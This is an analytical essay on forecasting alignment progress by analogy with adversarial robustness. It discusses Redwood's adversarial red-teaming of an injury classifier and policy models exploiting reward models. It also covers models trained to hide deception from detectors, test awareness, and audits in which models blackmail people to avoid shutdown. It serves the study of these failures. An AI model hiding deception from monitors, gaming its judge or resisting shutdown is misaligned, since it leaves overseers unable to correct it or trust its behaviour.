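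Different problems can also be solved, or stay unsolved, together. In a discussion of Sempere's experiment, one commenter remarked that this correlation makes the 206 conjectures more like a single draw than 206 separate ones. A new tool that helps with one conjecture may help with dozens, and the number solved could then fall far outside the predicted range without showing much about how well Laplace's rule works in ordinary times.

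A forecaster can allow for this by averaging across scenarios, including ones in which the pace changes for everything at once. Suppose there is a 30% chance that effort on a problem rises tenfold for the next decade, perhaps because AI systems do much of the research, and a 70% chance that it stays the same. With a first-year chance of 1 in 50 and 12 failed years, and counting each year of tenfold effort as ten ordinary years, the ten-year chance of a solution is 62% in the first scenario and 14% in the second. The weighted average is 28.5%, about twice the figure without a change of pace. It depends far more on the 30% than on a few more or fewer years of past failure.

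## Which alignment problems resemble adversarial robustness?

Past progress on adversarial robustness helps forecast progress on an alignment problem only if the two are hard for the same reasons. Robustness requires a model to behave correctly on the worst input an attacker can find. Some alignment problems also require this, and progress on those that can avoid it may still be slow.

### Carlini's warning

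In the 2024 talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini offered alignment researchers the history of his own field as "a cautionary tale". The warning consists of two claims and a piece of advice:

- Researchers wrote over nine thousand papers on a small, well-defined problem and made very limited progress.
- Alignment problems are harder to define, and proposed solutions are harder to check.
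- Alignment researchers should therefore avoid goals that they can reach only by solving adversarial robustness too.

"Very limited progress" is a little harsh. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by almost 30 points between 2017 and 2024, although the best network still fails on more than a quarter of test images. The number of papers also exaggerates the effort, because a field can publish many papers without making many serious attempts at the problem. For example, Carlini played a recording of an attack on a defence from that year's leading computer-security conference. The defended network classified 92% of ordinary images correctly. Under the inventors' own attack, its accuracy on a sample of images rose to 100%, so the attack was clearly pushing the images in the wrong direction. Carlini changed one character of the code to reverse the direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

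The claim about definitions and checking holds up better. An image defence only has to preserve the original label. Carlini asked what mathematical function equals 1 whenever a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise, and had no answer. Even such a function would not be enough for an automated attack, which works by small improvements and needs a score that rises as it gets closer. Researchers often use the probability that the answer begins with "Sure, here is how to build a bomb". But if an attack fails to produce that opening, another way of asking may still get the instructions.

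Carlini accepts that a problem can be hard to check without being hard to solve. Text might be easier to defend than images, because an image may contain a million continuous values, while a prompt has perhaps a thousand words from a fixed vocabulary. Carlini worried more that someone might solve the problem and nobody would be able to tell.

The advice follows because, if a solution to one problem would also solve a second, the first is at least as hard as the second. Carrying out an alignment plan that needs a classifier nobody can fool is therefore at least as hard as building that classifier.

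It isn't clear which alignment plans need adversarial robustness. Carlini recommends thinking about attackers even when nobody expects an attack, because if a determined person can't make a model deceive its user, the model won't do so by chance. But a failure that takes an expert a week to find might never occur in ordinary use. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* relies on this difference when it argues that an AI system needs to behave safely only on the dangerous inputs it actually meets. How much easier that is than behaving safely on every input depends on what determines which inputs the system meets.

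### When one model learns to satisfy another

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from FAR.AI, argues that bad inputs can arise without a human attacker. Most alignment plans use helper models to train or check a main model. A common helper is a reward model, which learns from human judgements to score answers. Training then adjusts the main model to get higher scores. If the reward model wrongly gives some bad answers high scores, training pushes the main model towards those answers, even if nobody intended to exploit the error.

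The risk grows with the amount of selection. Suppose a judge gives its highest score to one in a million of a model's answers, and all of those answers are bad. If a developer generates 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance of keeping one of these bad answers is about 0.1%. With a million answers, it is 63%. Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse, because each high score makes similar answers more likely.

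The main model doesn't have to be sophisticated. FAR.AI's researchers trained an opponent that started from random play and learned to beat the Go program KataGo decisively, with as little as 0.3% of KataGo's training time, or 6% for a version with added defences. Reward models for language also give high scores to some gibberish, so developers usually penalise the main model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

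FAR.AI rated the risk for several alignment methods:

| Method | Main model's ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate between models | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation, amplified by consulting copies of the model | High | Low | Medium |
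| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

These ratings are subjective. Imitation is safer because the main model only has to match its examples, though this also limits it to roughly human performance. An auditing tool gives no training signal, so the main model has no direct incentive to fool it. Audits can still create indirect pressure, because a company that has spent heavily on a model will probably adjust the training and try again after a failed audit. Each retry is another chance for a flawed model to pass.

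FAR.AI's essay favours designs that still work when the helper models are weak. For instance, developers could regularly return the main model to an earlier version and retrain it with the latest judge. The judge would then only need to avoid being fooled repeatedly by the same trick. This is a good example of following Carlini's advice, because the plan no longer needs a judge that can't be fooled.

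### Does training search as hard as an attacker?

An attacker looks for the worst input, which may never appear in training. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 essay by Zack M. Davis, discusses the optimistic argument that image generators learn that faces have nostrils without anyone specifying this, so perhaps AI systems can learn human values from examples just as reliably.

One commenter replied that an image generator only has to produce another sample like those it has seen, so nobody would expect it to search for strange errors. That changes if a user asks for samples with an extremely high score. In a video game, for example, fewer than one in 10¹⁰⁰ random sequences of button presses might get past the first boss. A model trained on random play would never see a successful sequence, so its training examples would barely constrain what it produced when asked for one. The optimistic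 argument therefore works for mild selection but weakens as selection gets more extreme.

Developers might also be able to remove the errors. Davis describes an experiment in which Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo adversarially trained image classifiers and then attacked them with larger changes, up to an L2 distance of 30 (two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130). The changes that altered the classifiers' answers also altered the answers of people who saw the images for up to 0.8 seconds. Random changes of the same size had no effect on people. The robust classifiers had apparently learned something close to the boundaries people use. Davis took this as a clue that better methods, perhaps with more computation, could eventually remove the strange errors.

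In his 2018 dispute with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that no realistic amount of computing power would remove such errors. Christiano replied that adversarial training would probably work with enough data and a large enough network. Results on CIFAR-10 partly support both views. Larger networks and more data have kept helping, but Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance with the same methods would take about a billion times as much computation.

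Another commenter objected that adversarial training treats only the symptoms. The method also needs a list of permitted attacks and a correct answer for every altered input. An altered photograph can keep its original label, but nobody can list what a superintelligent system might try when it devises a plan, and people may misjudge the result. This seems a serious obstacle to using adversarial training on a model that judges complex plans, even if the method eventually works perfectly on photographs.

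### The same images with a less demanding test

CIFAR-10 is a useful comparison because researchers have also tested networks on its images with ordinary corruptions, such as noise and blur. RobustBench has a separate leaderboard for these tests. The underlying images and classes are the same, but nobody searches for the change that will do the most harm.

| Network | Unaltered images | Ordinary corruptions | Worst change up to 8/255 |
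|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 94.78% | 73.46% | 0% |
| NoisyMix, joint leader on corruptions | 96.73% | 92.78% | – |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | 92.23% | 82.82% | 66.56% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | – | 73.71% |

The best score on corrupted images is 19 points higher than the best score under attack. An ordinary network does about as well on corrupted images as the most robust network does under attack. Since the task is the same, most of the difference probably comes from requiring networks to handle the worst case.

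Training against attacks is also a poor substitute for training against corruptions. Rebuffi and colleagues' network was once the most robust to attacks, but it scores ten points below the leading network on corrupted images.

The comparison is less clear about the speed of progress. Accuracy on corrupted images has risen 19 points from the ordinary network's score, while accuracy under attack has risen 74 points from zero. The top corruption score dates from early 2022 at the latest, so it has stood even longer than the top score under attack. But that corruption score has little room to rise, because it is only four points below the same network's accuracy on unaltered images.

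Accuracy on the corruption benchmark was much easier to bring near its limit. A single method from 2020, AugMix, reached 89.09%, which was about four-fifths of the total gain. Progress under attack took years of larger networks and more training data, and still left a wide gap. This is only one pair of benchmarks, but it suggests that progress on problems with a worst-case requirement may take a lot of resources and stop well short of the goal, even if the yearly gains aren't small.

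### Redwood Research's injury classifier

Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, found the same contrast with text. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to build a system that could continue a story without injuring any characters. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and proposed a fourth. A classifier then accepted or rejected the sentence, and after a rejection the language model tried again. The researchers chose injuries as an arbitrary stand-in for catastrophes and aimed for a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injury.

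The researchers hired contractors to write descriptions of injuries that the classifier would miss, then trained the classifier on them. The contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand, and GPT-3 paraphrased these to make another 12,514. For a stronger attack, the researchers built a tool that suggested replacement words and ranked them by how much each lowered the classifier's injury score. Contractors used the tool to produce 4,904 more training examples.

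The system was very reliable on ordinary stories. About 2.4% of the language model's unfiltered sentences contained an injury. The first classifier, set to reject about a third of all proposals, cut this to roughly 0.003%, an estimate based on only two failures in about 100,000 test examples. Adversarial training lowered the rate to 0.002%, a difference too small to measure reliably.

Adversarial training had a clearer effect on attackers. Contractors using the tool needed 26 minutes to find each failure instead of 13. That is still not much time for a classifier that was supposed never to fail and that, even before adversarial training, made a mistake on only about one ordinary sentence in 33,000.

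Redwood soon became more critical of its own work. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Ziegler (2022) wrote that the team "fell well short" of its target and regretted the positive tone of the original announcement. One later failure, which took about 40 minutes to find, described a character's eyes exploding and his instant death, yet the classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of containing an injury. An informal test had suggested that the word-replacement tool made contractors ten times as fast, but follow-up experiments found that it made them only twice as fast, at least for the mild failures they usually found.

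Ziegler blamed several choices the team had made. The team told the contractors to push the injury score as low as possible, so they mostly wrote borderline injuries. The team updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with its best tools. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise the style of the attacks without getting much better at recognising injuries. Ziegler concluded that the project had neither achieved robustness nor shown that the approach couldn't work.

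Ziegler also thought the task differed from alignment in an important way, because a classifier can miss an injury simply by misunderstanding the sentence, whereas the catastrophes that most worry alignment researchers require skill. An AI system that can hack a data centre and feed its operators false information, for example, should find it easy to refrain if its developers can give it the right incentives. On this view, the injury task was harder than alignment in one respect, because a system could fail it through incompetence as well as bad intentions.

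Redwood's co-founder Buck Shlegeris later said that the project had gone "surprisingly badly". In Shlegeris and Greenblatt's *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, he adds that it had little influence on constitutional classifiers, a later Anthropic project to block jailbreaks. Defences of commercial language models later improved much more by a similar measure. The UK AI Security Institute's experts needed about 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for one leading model as for an earlier one. The tasks and attackers differed, but a forecast based on Redwood's result would have underestimated how much harder companies could make an attack.

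### Which earlier research was the right comparison?

In 2023, critics of Redwood called the failure "wholly unsurprising" after almost a decade of failed defences against adversarial examples. Dan H, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought a better reference class was research in which people write text to fool a language model and researchers then train the model on that text.

The text research is closer to Redwood's project than the image research is, because its attackers are people who can write almost anything. Attacks on images usually make tiny changes that a computer finds by following gradients. But the text research was only a few years old and had no single score like robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Ziegler and colleagues also point out that most earlier teams had chosen tasks on which unaided people could easily find failures, while Redwood's contractors began to struggle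 after the first rounds of training.

Both reference classes gave good reason to doubt that Redwood would build a classifier that never failed. They were much less useful for predicting whether the time needed for an attack would double or rise a hundredfold, which matters more for practical safety. A forecaster who asked only whether Redwood would "solve" the problem could have been right using either class.

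One of the project's advisers defended the choice of problem, arguing that almost any ambitious project looks doomed after it fails and that Redwood's real mistake was taking too long to notice that its methods weren't working. His argument is a fair defence of trying, since a small chance of a major advance can justify the attempt, but it isn't a reason to have expected success.

### Five alignment problems compared

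The table below compares adversarial robustness with five alignment problems. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the developers wanted. Scalable oversight means helping people judge work they couldn't reliably judge alone. Interpretability means studying a model's internal calculations to work out how it produces its answers.

| Problem | Worst-case demand | Clear metric | Cheap checking | Gains from scale | Commercial incentive |
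|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness on CIFAR-10 | Strong | Yes | Yes | Some, at high cost | Weak |
| Reward hacking | Strong if training uses the judge's score | Partial | Sometimes | Unclear | Strong |
| Scalable oversight | Strong if training uses the judge's score | Weak | No | Unclear | Moderate |
| Interpretability | Weak for ordinary explanations | Partial | No | Little | Moderate |
| Detecting deception | Depends on how developers use the detector | Partial | Only with planted cases | Unclear | Moderate |
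| Resisting manipulated instructions | Strong | Partial | Sometimes | Some | Strong |

These ratings are rough judgements. The evidence is strongest for manipulated instructions and weakest for reward hacking and scalable oversight, where the ratings rely mainly on FAR.AI's reasoning from 2023.

Manipulated instructions are the closest match to adversarial robustness, because a real attacker chooses the input. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised against expecting a complete fix. But a tester can plant an instruction and check whether the model obeys it. Longer reasoning also helped considerably in the 2025 tests by Wu and colleagues. Companies have a strong reason to work on the problem, since customers won't trust an assistant that obeys strangers. Practical safety could therefore improve faster than robustness on CIFAR-10 did, even if a complete solution is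 just as far off.

Developers have a similar commercial incentive to fix reward hacking, because a customer who pays for working software doesn't want code that merely passes the tests. The effect of scale is harder to predict. A larger judge may make fewer errors, but a larger main model may be better at finding the ones that remain.

Carlini's warning seems most worrying for scalable oversight, which combines pressure on the judge with work that people can't easily check, so a failure might go unnoticed. Giving the judge more computation may help but not be enough. FAR.AI gives an example from Go, where searching through possible moves strengthens a program's judgement. One early opponent beat KataGo in 99% of games when KataGo didn't search, but lost once KataGo searched 32 positions per move. A later opponent still won 76% of games when KataGo searched 10 million.

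Progress on interpretability has been slow even without an attacker, so a worst-case requirement can't be the only sign that a problem will be slow to solve. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt tried to explain how small language models choose between "is" and "was" in ordinary text. He found many overlapping rules and no simple way to reproduce the models' predictions except by training another model. Redwood also developed a method for scoring explanations, and published explanations of other behaviours scored poorly. Greenblatt thinks larger models mostly don't make the task easier.

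How closely detecting deception resembles adversarial robustness depends partly on developers' choices. In auditing games, researchers give a model a hidden flaw and others try to find it. Greenblatt, discussing these games with Shlegeris, believes fairly simple tools would have been enough in the cases so far. Current models also write out much of their reasoning in readable text, although future designs may not. If developers use a detector only to monitor a finished model, the model gets little training in fooling it. If they train the model until the detector stops raising alarms, they may get a model that hides its deception better, and the detector then has to withstand the same kind of search for weaknesses as a reward model.

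## What have people predicted about solving alignment problems?

The two best-known deadlines for solving alignment problems fall in 2027, so neither had passed by December 2026. OpenAI set one, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set the other. Both were goals, though they are easy to mistake for forecasts. Most actual forecasts are vaguer, and few include a test that could prove them wrong.

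### OpenAI's deadline of July 2027

In July 2023, OpenAI formed a team to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", where superintelligence means AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes a plan to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on vast amounts of computing power to work out how to align superintelligence. To make sure this system was trustworthy, the team would use AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. It would also search automatically for bad behaviour and suspicious internal calculations, and deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them.

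According to a footnote, solving the problem includes convincing "the machine learning and safety community" that it has been solved. This test is better than none, but it doesn't specify how many people must be convinced.

Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever, explained the date in a podcast interview, Filan's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The team wanted an ambitious goal that felt achievable and would still be useful if AI advanced very quickly, so the deadline reflected both when people might need a solution and how long the research might take. Leike wanted to know by mid-2025 which techniques could align the automated researcher, and to have mostly finished building it by mid-2026 if models were capable enough. If the team missed its goal, it would have to tell the public. Leike also told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the approach was "pretty likely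 going to work", but this forecast had no date or number.

OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike left. The company had promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 on the team's work over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six unnamed people familiar with the team who said it never got close to that amount. One said nobody had defined how to calculate the 20%, so it could have meant equal yearly shares, or 1% or 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

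The team's dissolution is therefore poor evidence about how hard the problem is. *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, a commentary on the original announcement, objected that the plan did not seem to make the hard parts of the problem easier. That may be true, but the plan never received the resources needed to test it.

Forecasters think success by the deadline is very unlikely. On the day of the announcement, NMorrison (2023) asked Metaculus forecasters *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges*, with a closing date of June 30, 2027. They gave it a 1% chance in September 2025, and the forecast was still 1% in June 2026, by which time 218 people had answered. The question is about an announcement, so a false claim of success by OpenAI might count, while a solution from another company would not.

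Two markets on Manifold, a site where people mostly bet play money, have resolved to "no" on OpenAI's Superalignment project, but neither result shows that the technical problem was too hard. *Will Superalignment succeed, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky?* counted the team's dissolution as a failure, so it resolved in May 2024, three years before the deadline. *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research* left its creator to decide what counted as significant.

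In September 2025, Manifold's market *Will OpenAI publicly state that they know how to safely align* implied a 21% chance that the company would claim by the end of 2029 to have the necessary techniques. Only 12 people had traded on it, so the figure means little.

OpenAI also disbanded a seven-person "mission alignment" team in early 2026, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Despite the name, the team's job was to promote the company's stated mission, so its end has little bearing on the 2027 deadline.

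### Anthropic's interpretability goal for 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei set Anthropic the goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. His forecast in the same essay was later. He would "bet strongly" that within 5 to 10 years, between 2030 and 2035, interpretability will be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, like an MRI scan for models. Quoting only the 2027 goal makes him sound several years more optimistic than he was.

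The goal will be hard to score because nobody knows how many problems a model has. If researchers plant ten flaws in a model and their tools find eight, the tools might still find a much smaller share of the flaws that arise by accident in training. Amodei doesn't list the problems or specify a required detection rate. The date is also unclear, since "by 2027" could mean the start of the year or the end.

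Some evidence from 2025 was encouraging. Anthropic had one group plant a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and asked other groups to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Anthropic's researchers had also found over 30 million features, or internal representations of concepts, in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. But Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more, in which case they had found at most about 3% of Sonnet's.

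Other researchers were lowering their ambitions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by a Google DeepMind team in late 2025, describes the team's move away from reverse-engineering whole models and towards methods it can test on practical tasks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), the team's leader, Neel Nanda, gave the example of Anthropic researchers studying whether a Claude model behaved differently when it recognised that it was being tested. A simple way of adjusting the model's internal signals worked better than more complex methods. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, Nanda no longer sees a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

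Nanda's change of mind counts more against Amodei's 5-to-10-year bet than against the 2027 goal, because a simple tool might detect most problems without a full account of the model, just as a doctor can detect a fever without knowing its cause. Detecting them reliably is the difficult part, since a tool that works on ordinary flaws could still miss one that a model has learned to hide. Some interpretability researchers dislike the change of direction. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, argues that when interpretability has to compete with simpler methods on practical scores, work survives if it scores well, whether or not it produces understanding.

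### What surveys and forecasters say

Surveys have mostly asked how hard alignment is or whether researchers are on track, not when they will solve it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 15% of those invited. Some respondents read a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI system will carry out a request exactly as stated, even when the result isn't what people wanted. Of these, 36% said this problem was harder than other problems in AI, and 21% said it was much harder.

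Those answers don't imply a date for solving alignment problems. Many AI problems that looked hard in 2023 have since been solved quickly, and a problem can be harder than those and still take only a few years. Most respondents also weren't alignment specialists, and the survey found that small changes in wording could greatly change answers to other questions.

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports a 2024 survey of about 125 alignment researchers, recruited through posts on two forums. They generally disagreed that research was on track to solve alignment before AGI arrives, most often choosing "somewhat disagree". They were most enthusiastic about interpretability and testing models for dangerous behaviour, and less enthusiastic about plans like OpenAI's, in which AI does the alignment research. Only about 40% had been in the field for two years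 or more, so the results are better evidence of the field's mood than of experienced researchers' judgement.

The February 2026 *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* asked 59 people at a summit about risks, AGI dates and spending priorities. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with answers from 5% to 95%. This includes the risk that people use well-aligned AI to seize power, so it is not an estimate of the chance that alignment fails. The organisers had invited people who already worked on such risks, which probably pushed the estimates up. In written memos, attendees disagreed about how well alignment was going.

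In the most direct forecasting question about a solution, *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029* (2025), Metaculus users predict what share of the experts will consider the techniques of the time sufficient. The forecast was about 30% in March 2025, 41% that September and 20% in June 2026. These are predicted shares of experts, not probabilities that alignment will be solved. Only 37 people had taken part by June 2026, two more than in September, so a few people changing their minds may explain most of the movement.

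### Is alignment as big a job as the Apollo program?

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, drew a scale of how hard alignment might be. It runs from trivial to impossible, with the steam engine, the Apollo program and P versus NP in between. The 2026 essay *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* tries to place alignment on that scale by counting person-years of work.

| Project | Estimated person-years | Period | What the estimate covers |
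|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety | 15,000–30,000 | about 1700–1900 | Safety work only, including boiler inspections |
| Apollo program | 3.3–3.7 million | 1903–1972 | All the rocketry that led to the moon landings |
| P versus NP | 3,000–6,000 so far | since 1971 | Mathematical research |
| AI safety and alignment | 3,600–27,000 so far | since 2001 | Safety research and some related theory |

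The method compares alignment with each earlier project when that project had taken the same amount of work. Steam engine safety reached 10,000 person-years in the 1880s, when it was nearly complete. Rocketry reached 10,000 around 1950, when engineers were still improving on the German V-2. The essay suggests that alignment is less finished than steam engine safety was at that point but further along than rocketry, so its difficulty is probably between theirs. It also offers a guess that alignment is 10 to 20% done.

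If progress is proportional to effort, that guess and the essay's middle figure of 10,000 person-years so far imply that the whole job would take 50,000 to 100,000 person-years. The essay's full range gives 18,000 to 270,000, and even the highest total is less than a tenth of the effort that went into Apollo.

These numbers are very uncertain. The author got most of them by asking AI models for rough estimates, and the estimates differed between models. For safety research so far, one of Claude's ranges was 5,300 to 8,700 person-years and one of ChatGPT's was 12,000 to 26,000. The author could not find a clear reason for the difference and used the lowest and highest figures from all the estimates.

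The comparison also depends heavily on which jobs count. Boiler inspectors account for about two-thirds of the steam engine total, and most of their work was routine checking. Without them, steam engine safety took only about 2,600 to 9,500 person-years. Alignment has probably used more than that already, which would rule out the "steam engine" level. The Apollo estimate, by contrast, includes all engineering, because safety work was too hard to separate from the rest.

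A deeper problem with the method is that Olah's scale ranks P versus NP as harder than Apollo, even though the estimated effort spent on it so far is about a thousandth of Apollo's. The essay acknowledges this, and suggests that beyond Apollo the scale measures how much a problem needs new ideas that money can't easily buy. Person-years can measure how much work people have done on alignment, but not how much alignment needs such ideas. Adversarial robustness is another reason for caution, since thousands of papers did not bring it close to a solution.

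The "10 to 20% done" figure therefore carries most of the argument, and it is one person's judgement.

### Why some researchers became more optimistic

In 2026, Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* described several researchers who had become much less worried. Adrià Garriga-Alonso had left an AI safety job in December 2025 because he thought current strategies would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative work. David Dalrymple, who runs a research programme at a UK government agency, had cut his estimate of the risk that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

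The best evidence for this optimism comes from Leike, who now works at Anthropic. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) describes automated audits in which one AI model puts another in a tempting situation, such as facing imminent shutdown, and tries to make it misbehave. A third model judges the result. On this measure, Claude models improved greatly between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's models improved too. Anthropic's researchers also wrote training material aimed at "agentic misalignment", which includes blackmailing people to avoid being shut down, and the measured rate of this behaviour then fell to "essentially 0".

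This is real progress, and it came from simple methods. But the audits measure only empirical robustness, so a stronger auditor could find more failures. Training against a known failure can also leave related ones in place, as it did with KataGo.

A model might also behave well because it recognises a test. Leike's team removed a set of training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 more aware of being tested, and the finished model was less aware and better behaved. The team's best guess is that test awareness explains only a small part of the improvement. Leike calls the audits "very imperfect" but the best measure available.

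Leike does not treat these results as evidence about superintelligence. People can still read and understand what current models produce, so researchers are working "on easy mode". Anthropic also made little progress in 2025 on helping people judge difficult tasks with no clear right answer, although much of its oversight research went into that problem.

Garriga-Alonso argues that developers can survive many failures, because AI improves smoothly and no single new model will gain a decisive advantage. This is a good reason to expect progress on failures that people notice and survive. The argument is weaker for a model that hides its failures, since people can't correct mistakes they haven't found.

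The pessimists' main argument has the opposite weakness. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger agrees that current models are mostly well aligned, but expects the crucial difficulty to come with systems smarter than people. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt told Transformer that once models are far beyond human ability, "lots of stuff starts breaking down". Both predictions could easily be right, but good behaviour from today's models is hardly evidence against them. Neither includes a level of ability at which the trouble should begin, so even if a somewhat superhuman model behaved well, a pessimist could still say that the hard part lay ahead.

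Hubinger and Leike both think that current models are fairly well aligned and that nobody has solved the problem of overseeing much smarter ones. Their remaining disagreement is about how much the alignment of current models should reassure anyone about that problem.

### Which predictions have already failed?

Few predictions about alignment have clearly failed, and some of the failed ones were pessimistic. In early 2025, Leike was nervous enough about deception and cheating in the newest models to write an internal memo at Anthropic. He now says it "didn't age well", because the next models behaved better. He gives a specific reason for changing his mind, but he is judging his own prediction by his own company's tests.

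In 2019, leading researchers were still debating whether AI could ever learn to understand human values, since the most successful systems of the time learned by trial and error in games and simulations. Language models have since gained a good understanding of those values from human writing, but a model can understand what people want and still pursue something else.

If Kahn's sources are right, the clearest failure on the optimistic side is OpenAI's promise of computing power, though that was a broken commitment rather than a mistaken forecast. Leike's milestone for mid-2026 is harder to judge. In January 2026 he described the automated researcher as "in sight", so it was not finished then, but the milestone depended on how capable models were and on a team that no longer existed.

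*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Paul Christiano as saying that "clean algorithmic problems are usually solvable in 10 years, or provably impossible". Adversarial robustness fits this rule badly, since after 12 years researchers have neither reached human-level robustness on CIFAR-10 nor proved it impossible. Christiano could reply that "usually" allows exceptions, or that a problem defined by human categories isn't clean. His conclusion that early failures are weak evidence of a problem's difficulty holds up better than the ten-year figure, because 12 years of failure barely change a forecast that was cautious to begin with.

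People may never be able to test estimates of extinction risk fairly. Humanity's survival would be consistent with both Dalrymple's old estimate of 40–50% and his new one of 5–8%, although the lower estimate would score better. Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" has the same problem, and "badly" is undefined. The 2027 deadlines are more useful despite their flaws, because people can at least check what OpenAI and Anthropic have produced by then.

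## Does AI-run research make the past pace a poor guide?

People did almost all of the past research on adversarial robustness, so anyone who uses its record as a base rate is assuming that future research will involve about the same effort and ideas. By late 2026, AI systems were proving famous conjectures and running machine-learning experiments, often at a small fraction of the cost of a human researcher. For someone who began with a first-year chance of 1 in 50 and has seen 12 years pass without a solution, the effort-weighted formula gives a 14% chance of a solution within ten years at the past rate of effort. If each year of research now contained thirty times as much effort, that chance would rise to 83%.

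How far this objection goes depends on how cheaply anyone can tell a real solution from a false one.

### What happened in mathematics

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), establish that no formula-like recipe with polynomially many additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of every matrix. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge also proved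 the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859.

Mathematicians used to resolve about 0.6% to 1% of famous conjectures a year. If each had an independent 1% chance, the chance of getting all three of these results in the same year would be one in a million. The base rate was a bad guide to 2026, but that figure exaggerates how bad, because nobody picked the three problems in advance and the same new tools helped with all of them.

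A fairer test comes from predictions that the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) made in January. It gave AI about a 20% chance of writing, by the end of the year, a paper that a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science could publish. By August, AI agents had found machine-checked proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions. The blog's author judged that AI had essentially exceeded the forecast, although it might still explain its results too badly to write the paper alone. AI was still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests, which had been given the same chance. The author had picked the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and noted that this favours AI.

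### How good is AI at choosing experiments?

Robustness research needs experiments, which take computing time however clever the researcher is. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI systems use that time on eight machine-learning tasks, whose subjects included making models resist adversarial prompts.

To separate judgement from programming skill, they split each attempt between two agents. The model under test described experiments and interpreted the results, while a coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. The research problem and the hardware were fixed too. Each attempt had one H100, a data-centre AI chip, for up to 40 hours of computing. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and the best human attempt at each task became the baseline. The main measure was

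compute multiplier = (computing time the expert needed to reach a score) ÷ (computing time the model needed to reach the same score)

If the expert used all 40 hours to reach a final score and the model reached the same score in 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs.

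The speed multiplier of the leading models had doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the score that models reached by the end of their 40 hours, relative to the expert's score, doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. The trend in final scores matters more for CIFAR-10, because the open question is whether anyone can get well beyond 74%, and reaching 74% faster wouldn't answer it.

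The multiplier also applies only to experiments and doesn't reduce the computation needed to train a robust network. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human-level performance with existing methods would take about a billion times the computation used for the current record. An AI researcher would have to discover a method that needs far less computation.

TasteVal can't settle whether AI systems can make that kind of discovery. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI systems' final submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions didn't either: 20% were standard recipes, 72% were combinations of published parts and 8% had modified parts. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something new.

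The tasks also came with a fast and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop wasn't statistically significant, and the model was at a disadvantage because the experts it was compared with had seen their scores. The result is still a reason to expect less from AI on problems where researchers have to invent their own measure of progress. Even with a score, Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check that an improvement wasn't luck, whereas the best human experts did.

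### AI agents as alignment researchers

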